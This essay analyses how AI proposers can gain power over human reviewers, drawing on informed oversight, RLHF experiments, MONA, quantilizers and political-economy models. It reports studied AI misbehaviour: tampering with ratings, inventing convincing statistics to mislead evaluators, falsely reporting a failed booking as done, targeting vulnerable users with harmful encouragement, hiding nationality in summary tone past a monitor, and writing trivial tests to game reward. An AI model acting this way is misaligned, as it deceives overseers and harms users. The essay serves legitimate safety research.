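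Christiano calls the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it formally. Agent A produces an output, y, and overseer B gives A a reward, B(y). B wants A to try its best to maximise U(y), the true value of y. Rewarding A with B(y) achieves this if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to A, meaning that B may make mistakes, but A can't predict their direction.

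Suppose B asks for an original picture. An original is worth 10 to B and a copy is worth nothing. B can't tell them apart but believes that one good-looking picture in ten is a copy, so B rates each good-looking picture 9, which is sensible given what B knows. But A knows which pictures it copied, and that 9 is far too high for those. Copies and originals get the same rating, so A will copy if copying is easier.

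B can have this problem even if it is smarter than A. A knows where the picture came from because A made it, while B would have to compare it with every picture in existence to find out. The dispatcher reviewing a delivery plan is in B's position. The software may have based the nine o'clock delivery on an out-of-date staff rota, but the dispatcher sees only a timetable.

One possible solution is to let B see A's thought processes as well as the result, so that B has all of A's information. *Informed oversight* notes that B must then understand something about how A's mind is built. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers another of Christiano's suggestions, in which A explains each action and its reward is B's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This fails when a good explanation lowers the rating by more than it adds to the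 reward. If admitting that it copied something would lower A's rating by nine points and add two for informativeness, A would get a higher reward by saying little. B could also refuse every action it doesn't understand, but that would rule out many of the good actions that are the reason for asking the AI.

These objections are still being discussed. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), starts from an argument by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's later verdict has a reason to brainwash them, but an agent that evaluates its plans by the person's present views doesn't, because the person would now hate the idea. Demski saw two problems with the second kind of agent. It would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned stand-in for the person, which might drift from the original. The stand-in also can't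 judge an idea in nanotechnology that the person has never heard of.

Byrnes doubts the methods Christiano proposed for dealing with these problems, but thinks the idea might work without them. He cites human pride as evidence. Someone who admires an honest friend will often refuse to trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, even if the trick would work, because they imagine what the friend would think of the plan. So a general intelligence can work this way at least sometimes. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this leads to a method for building safe AI.

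### Rating one action while taking another

The AI might also interfere with the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction scores. The assistant could raise its scores by making the user easier to please.

A person could prevent some of this by rating every action before the AI takes it, as in the AI-proposes design. Taking an action can't corrupt a rating given beforehand, though the AI's description of the action still can. Uesato and colleagues consider rating in advance impractical for training, because the AI has to wait for a person at every step. Their method, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the AI independently draws two actions from its policy, its current rule for choosing what to do. It carries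 out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then changes only how likely the AI is to choose the action it asked about.

Suppose the AI can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the AI is rated on the action it takes, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled, meaning the rated action is chosen independently of the action taken, and the AI tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 10 to half of all ratings, whichever action is being rated, so the ratings average 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The AI learns to work, and the gap stays at 1 however often it tampers.

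The proof uses the same idea. Let δ(s,k) be the overseer's true approval of the queried action k in situation s. Let c be what tampering adds, and let ∇log π(k|s) be the change to the policy π that makes k more likely. The average training update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last factor is always zero, so the tampering contributes nothing. Splitting off c this way is valid only because the AI chose k separately from the action that caused c.

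It also requires c to be the same for every query, which is a strong assumption. Decoupling protects against an AI that raises all of its scores by putting the dispatcher in a good mood, but not against one that persuades the dispatcher that diverting lorries is always a good idea, because that raises the ratings of only one kind of plan. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break the assumption.

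The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its own score by pushing a block. Each result below is the average of two training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
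| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which rates each action by its expected long-term value and so removes the agent's reason to set up later tampering. Decoupling brought the tampering rate down to that of an agent with nothing to gain from touching the blocks. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes the agent tampered without setting it off. The approval came from a network already trained to do the task, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could mislead a person.

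### Models that learned to sound right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on people. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method that Christiano helped develop. Developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is a rough version of approval direction, but it uses quick judgements instead of long thought.

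In one task, the model answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

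They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The readers could refer to the story, the students could run the code, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
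|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

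The evaluators worked at least as long after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540). The trained model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model often contradicted itself. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program that passed an evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

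There is a serious problem with how Wen and colleagues got these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. A model trained this way has little to learn except how to sound plausible, because it usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check the answer it gives.

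Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return. So the original result also depended on something about the older model or its prompt. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

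Wen's team told the critics that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, retrain on the programs, or retrain with the specific reward model.

I expect the measurements of the human evaluators to hold up better than the explanation of them. Evaluators who had the story in front of them approved 70% of the wrong answers, so an AI trained to sound plausible can fool a careful person who has three minutes to check its answer. The study is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such an AI.

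### Users who reward the wrong thing

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had co-led a study that reached a similar conclusion, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, simulated by other language models, instead of ratings from paid evaluators. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, collected their ratings and trained on the best and worst conversations.

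In the four kinds of conversation, users talked through a personal problem, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost always behaved well in most of these. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed but users couldn't see this, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

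Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior.

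The users were simulated, which limits what the experiments prove, and Williams and colleagues say that one of the four settings is unrealistic. But they usefully distinguish paid evaluators from users. A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general, whereas it may know a lot about a user. The reviewer in an AI-proposes design is more like a user, because the same dispatcher may approve the same system's plans every day.

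### What newer work adds

A public case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in commercial use have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on user feedback, which they think is importantly different from training on feedback from paid evaluators.

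*Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests the difference may be a matter of degree. It measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48% over the original model. All four kinds became more common in the paper's Marketplace test. Paltering is especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because checking each statement won't reveal it.

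Human raters tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and reward models learn this preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which this bias passes from the preference data into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. Knowing these conditions should make it easier to detect sycophancy before training, by auditing the ratings.

The most recent experiment is more encouraging about remedies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) trained models to change people's beliefs and rewarded them only for the size of the change. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because the reward didn't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account improved behaviour and also made the models more persuasive.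 Making a proposer honest may therefore reduce its effectiveness less than one might fear. But the reward has to depend on whether the proposer is honest, which brings back the informed oversight problem.

Most of the detailed evidence still comes from small or old models. Wen and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues used models with up to 27 billion. Neither study shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 mislead reviewers. More capable models may have less need to bluff, as the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests, but they can also bluff better. I don't think the published experiments show which effect is larger.

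### Rewarding one step at a time

An AI that acts over many steps can also win approval by taking a harmless-looking early step that makes a later one score better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the action a that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later:

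r(s,a) + expected future rewards

MONA drops the future rewards and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to detect cheating, because the AI gains nothing from preparing to cheat later.

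In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so trivial tests lead to a total of 1.9 rather than 1.5, and the model learns to write them. MONA counts only the 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more measured reward, but the MONA models wrote better programs according to tests that neither had seen.

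The second experiment used loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and the monitor almost never applied a penalty.

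The model trained without MONA had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When Farquhar and colleagues changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Both summaries reported the same figures, and a reviewer would have found nothing false in either, which shows how much power a proposer gets from writing the description. The MONA model didn't do this, and it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

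The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task after one box. An agent that planned ahead learned to block the camera with a box and score twice. The MONA agent didn't block the camera, and MONA still worked when the approval was somewhat inaccurate, as long as the agent looked a few steps ahead.

The approval has to be a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the forecast with a test run, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the result became the approval for the first step. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. So the overseer should judge a plan by whether it seems good, not by how it turned out. This advice is uncomfortable because people usually learn to judge plans by their results.

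MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step, so the model can still flatter the overseer, or write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. It also keeps the model from learning some good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and that developers should first try better monitoring.

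### Separate proposers and critics

If a person can't judge what the AI proposes, another AI might help. *The Open Agency Model* describes a system with separate planners and critics. Drexler argues that the planners in such a system have to write their plans down for other systems to use, whereas a plan inside a single agent can stay hidden and be hard to interpret. Critics can then read the plans, and a poorly explained one is a good candidate for rejection. The planners also produce many plans and the system discards most of them, which should give better coverage than a single proposal from one planner.

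One reader of the essay thought the process might be too slow because it involved so many people and checks. Another, who defended the scheme, guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware. A more fundamental objection was that parts which are each mostly well behaved can still add up to a system that isn't, for example if they all benefit from larger budgets.

The scheme depends on critics that make different mistakes from the planners and from one another. Suppose each critic misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, three critics will all miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each critic's misses are flaws that no critic of that kind can detect, three critics will all miss about 5% of serious flaws, and adding more critics of that kind will barely help. If the planner trains against these critics, the flaws that remain will increasingly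 be ones they can't detect.

Two of the training experiments show this happening. Williams and colleagues had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, and the filter didn't catch this. In the loan experiment, the monitor and the decision-maker were fixed copies of the same Gemini model. The monitor watched for mentions of nationality and didn't react to the tone of the summaries, although the tone was enough to sway the decision-maker.

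Drexler suggests using differently trained models, which should help, but less so if their data and methods are still similar. A related field, AI control, studies how to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

A critic could also be a different kind of system from the planner, such as a proof checker. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposed that people and AI systems write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of what must not happen. Software would then prove limits on how badly a plan could do in that model before anyone used it. davidad now considers the draft largely outdated and has carried the approach into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Tone and flattery don't affect a proof checker, but it can only check a plan against what the model contains. If the model omits the fact that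 the last shop closes at eight, the checker can approve a plan in which the lorry arrives there at nine.

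## Formal models: the power of the proposer and the cost of searching widely

Critics and proof checkers can find fault with a plan, but they don't choose which plans reach the person. Some simple models from politics and economics show how much power that choice carries, and basic statistics shows what happens as the number of plans grows. Most of the numbers below are invented to show which assumption each effect depends on, and they don't estimate the size of the effects in practice.

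### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. A school board proposes a budget, and voters can approve or reject it but can't amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback that the law usually specifies, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter.

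In a version with a single judge, each possible plan is a point on a line, and everyone prefers plans closer to their own favourite. The judge's favourite is at 0, the proposer's is at 6 and the fallback is at 10. The judge prefers any plan between −10 and 10 to the fallback, so the proposer offers 6 and the judge accepts. The judge would have preferred any plan between −6 and 6, even though the proposer hasn't lied and the judge has chosen correctly between the two options available.

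In general, the judge accepts a plan x if |x| ≤ |f|, where f is the fallback. A fallback at 4 would limit the proposer to 4. A fallback at 20 would make no difference to a proposer that only wants 6, but one that wants more could get up to 20.

Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants to spend as much as possible. Suppose the typical voter wants a budget of £100 a head and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. This voter will approve anything up to £130 if rejection means spending £70, and anything up to £200 if rejection means spending nothing. A rule that forbids all spending without the voters' consent can therefore leave them with a budget further from what they want. Romer and Rosenthal expected the same problem with "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress, because few legislators would let an important programme's budget fall to zero.

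The matching rule for an AI is that nothing happens until a person approves. This rule gives the AI the most power when doing nothing would do the most harm, even though it sounds cautious. If the dispatcher's depot had a standing arrangement to hire a refrigerated van when a lorry broke down, the dispatcher would be freer to reject the AI's plans.

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter has no control over the fallback, but an AI that decides when to send its proposal has some. If it sends a plan after nine minutes instead of two, the food is warmer and the dispatcher has almost no time to think of another plan.

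### Drafting first, or adding a rival

If the judge has already drafted a plan at 3, the judge compares the AI's offer with 3 instead of 10 and rejects any offer more than 3 away from 0. The AI's best offer then falls from 6 to 3, which halves the judge's loss even if nobody carries out the draft.

The draft only has to be better than the fallback and ready to carry out, since the judge can't use a vague idea after rejecting the AI's proposal. The AI can still propose something better, such as a plan at 1 that the judge would never have thought of. A person who drafts first and then looks at the AI's proposals can therefore keep much of the coverage of an AI-proposes design while limiting the proposer's power.

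The benefit of the judge's draft depends on the AI's preferences. If the AI most prefers 2, it will offer 2 with or without a draft, and the judge will have wasted the time spent drafting. The judge must also be able to tell where a proposal lies, because a draft at 3 gives no protection if a clever description makes a plan at 6 look like one at 2.

A rival proposer can do more than a draft, provided it wants something quite different from the first AI. Suppose a second AI's favourite is −5. If the first AI offers 6, the second can win by offering −5. The first then does better by offering 4, and the second by offering −3. If they can keep responding, they end up close to 0. But if the second AI's favourite is 5, it offers 5 and the first has no reason to respond, because any plan the judge likes better is even further from what the first AI wants. The judge has gained only 1. Two copies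 of the same model would probably have similar favourites, as in this second case, and so might two models with similar training.

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would produce the voters' favourite or leave the setters some power. In *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2013) examined a middle case, in which the minority party in a legislature has some procedural rights and resources but fewer than the majority. They found important exceptions to the conclusions of earlier theories, which had given the minority no such rights or resources.

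### The right to decide and control of the decision

The judge in the setter model understands every proposal perfectly, but the judge in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) often doesn't. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. Some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss learns what all the projects are worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who is informed picks the best project for the boss. One who isn't accepts the subordinate's recommendation, which is better than nothing on average. Before the cost of studying the projects, the boss can expect

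E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is the value to the boss of the boss's favourite project, and α is the share of that value the boss gets on average from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and e is 0.9. A boss who has time to understand half the decisions can expect 50 + 27 = 77. If extra work leaves time to understand only one in ten, the boss can expect 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. The subordinate then controls 81% of the decisions instead of 45%, although the boss has kept every formal right.

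The overloaded boss would get only 10 by refusing everything they hadn't studied, so they aren't being careless. Telling reviewers to be more careful therefore won't achieve much unless they also get more time or fewer requests. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

They also note that the boss can either start studying a problem at the same time as the subordinate or wait for the report. External members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it. This also supports having the dispatcher draft a plan first, since a dispatcher who has tried to write one already knows something about the problem when the AI's plan arrives.

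In this model, subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so some firms do better with light supervision. This argument is probably much weaker for software, which doesn't get discouraged.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Park argues that an AI system that writes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park also points to a third party, the vendor, which trains values into the model that limit what it will recommend. A firm can change its prompts but not those values.

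Park tested this with 20 business decisions, each with two options, and with tasks in which the model ranked the interests of different stakeholders. The training made Llama, an open model, substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models, GPT and Claude, were about as rigid or more so. In the ranking tasks, the training shifted the model's priorities instead of making them neutral.

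These experiments measure what models recommend, not how managers respond, so they support the claim about vendors better than the claim about real authority. Some of the rigidity is also deliberate, because users could argue a fully persuadable model into something dangerous. The vendor has partly chosen the proposer's favourite point on the line, and the firm using the model may not know where it is.

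### More options and more disappointment

Searching through options can mislead a judge even when the proposer has no aims of its own. Suppose the judge scores several options and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an error. An option is more likely to score highest if its error is positive, so the winner's true value is usually lower than its score.

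Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example (quoted in *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest score averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. When they are 1 apart, the judge picks the right option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are 3 apart, the judge is right 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had led the original article to report 0.22 instead of 0.54.

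To see what a wider search does, let the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independently of the errors. Value and error then contribute equally to the scores, so on average the true value is half of any given score.

| Number of options | Score of the best-looking option | Its true value | True value a perfect judge would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
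| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Under these assumptions, more options always help. A dispatcher choosing from 100 plans does about three times as well as one choosing from three. But the gap between the chosen plan's score and its actual value also grows, from 0.60 to 1.77, so a dispatcher who believes the scores will be more disappointed, even though the chosen plan is better.

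The remedy is to reduce the scores before relying on them. Smith and Winkler did this with a method that *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the example above, the correction halves every score, which changes what the judge expects but not which option they choose.

Correcting the scores for error can change the choice when some options are harder to judge than others. Each score is multiplied by 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of its error. Suppose a familiar plan scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unusual one scores 2 with an error variance of 3. The corrected scores are 1.2 and 0.5, so the familiar plan is the better choice. A wide search by an AI is likely to find many unusual plans, and a reviewer who doesn't correct their scores will choose too many of them.

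A wider search is also wasted if the judge can't tell the options apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four options worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If an AI judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is random and worth about 0.74 on average.

### When a wider search makes things worse

The table assumes that errors are equally large for good and bad options, and that very large errors are extremely rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without the second assumption when true values have an upper limit. With normal errors, the chosen option keeps getting better as the search widens. With Laplace errors, which produce large mistakes more often, it improves for a while and then levels off. With even heavier tails, its average value eventually falls back to that of an option picked at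 random, because an extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a great option.

Dropping the first assumption can be worse. If the judge makes its largest errors on the worst options, even normally distributed errors can eventually make the top-scoring option worse than a random one.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more. A few candidates are enough for the higher average to show. With many, the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one. This happens at roughly

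n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

candidates, where the μs are the average scores of right (c) and wrong (w) answers and the σs are their standard deviations. If right answers average one point more and have a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 3,000 when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, but only 7 when it is 1.5. A small change in how the judge treats bad options can therefore turn a safe search into a harmful one.

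Such failures seem uncommon in the tests so far. Gui and colleagues used learned reward models to judge language models' answers in several fields and found few declines, all in code generation. But they tested only 32 answers per question. They also prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the search reaches about 1/δ candidates, so their test would probably miss a flaw in the top thousandth.

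In another of their experiments, reward models judged up to 256 candidate answers to each maths problem. None got clearly worse with more candidates when they were given both the question and the answers. With only the answers, one model did best with 4 candidates, and its choices were right 6 percentage points less often with 256. Putting a placeholder where the question had been reduced this decline to less than one point, so the lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

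### One harmful option in a thousand

The independence of errors and values also rules out an option that looks good because of what makes it harmful. A delivery plan might look unusually cheap because it quietly skips the drivers' legal rest breaks. Suppose one option in 1,000 is harmful and always gets the highest score. By the same arithmetic as for flawed entries on an oracle's list, the chance that a set of N options contains at least one is

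1 − 0.999ᴺ

and whenever one is there, the judge picks it. The last column below assumes that a harmful option is worth −20 and that the others behave as in the earlier table.

| Number of options | Chance of a harmful option | Average value of the judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −11.8 |

The best number of options here is about 15. If none were harmful, more options would always be better, so the case for a wide search depends on whether the judge has a blind spot and how harmful the options in it are. Both are hard to know in advance. A dispatcher who looked at ten plans a day would see a harmful one only about once every 100 days, and might conclude that searching through 1,000 would be safe too.

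The table also assumes that the proposer draws options at random. An AI trained for approval may learn to look for whatever scores highly, and could find the blind spot far sooner than a random search would. Even if the AI shows the reviewer only one plan, N in the table is the number of plans it considered, which the reviewer usually doesn't know.

### Choosing at random from the better options

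One response is to rely less on the top score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on AI models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, the software more often chose actions whose scores were too high. Choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly, and no single setting worked best for every type of error.

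Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a version of this idea with a guarantee. It starts from a source of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest expected value. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

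The guarantee comes from a short calculation. If the human source produces action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with a probability of at most D(a)/q, because it discards some actions and shares their probability among the rest. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm = Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a)/q

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of picking a. The right-hand side is the human source's expected harm divided by q. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the human source would. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful for this to hold.

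Suppose the quantilizer draws 1,000 human-like delivery plans, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and picks one of them at random. The harmful plan from the last example appears once in 1,000 draws on average, and whenever it appears, its score puts it among the 100. The quantilizer picks it about 1% of the time, while an AI that always took the top plan would pick it 63% of the time. After accounting for the harm, the quantilizer's choice has an average value of about 1.03, slightly better than the 0.88 from taking the best of ten plans, which carries the same risk.

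*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Choosing at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a search for the most extreme apple might lead straight to the rotten one.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It is only as good as the source. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. Data on what dispatchers have done will include their bad habits, and an AI that imitates dispatchers may do so imperfectly.
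- It weakens over repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, a harmful combination of two actions can become 100 times as likely as under the human source, and a harmful sequence of six can become a million times as likely. The AI could apply q to the whole sequence at once, but it would then have much less room to improve on the human.
- Ordinary human actions can carry large harms that their benefits outweigh. If the average human plan does 5 units of harm and 6 of good, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do up to 50 units of harm, and nothing guarantees that the good will grow to match.
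- It rarely picks actions that people rarely take, and never picks those they never take. This excludes some of the best options as well as the worst.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee is useful only if the score's errors are mainly overestimates. If the score can overestimate or underestimate an action's value by any amount, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this assumption as more suitable for a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have large and distant effects.

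Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards, so the system that maximised its points leaned over and fell. Maximising failed in a similar way on the other two tasks, driving a car over a hill and playing pinball. The quantilizers beat maximising on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, so the theory didn't predict very well where quantilizers would help.

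### A biased evaluator with a fixed list

In a human-proposes design, the AI can't propose a plan at 6 to the judge, but it can still give biased advice about the judge's own plans. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

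Suppose the AI can predict exactly what share of the food will spoil, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The dispatcher wants to order replacements for exactly that share, but the AI's objective favors an order 0.1 higher. If the dispatcher believed exact figures, the AI would add 0.1 to each. The dispatcher would learn to subtract 0.1, the AI would then add 0.2, and the dispatcher could soon infer nothing from exact figures.

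A vaguer message can still be credible. If the AI reports only whether the share is below or above 0.3, the dispatcher orders the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the true share is exactly 0.3, the AI wants an order of 0.4, halfway between those two orders, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower order and above 0.3 the higher one, so it reports honestly. The AI could credibly distinguish seven ranges with a bias of 0.01, but it could convey nothing with a bias of 0.25 or more.

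The model assumes that the dispatcher knows the direction and size of the bias, which is unlikely with a present-day AI. A dispatcher who takes the AI's figures at face value will order 0.1 too much every time. Restricting the AI to evaluation limits the effect of biased scores, but it doesn't make the scores trustworthy.

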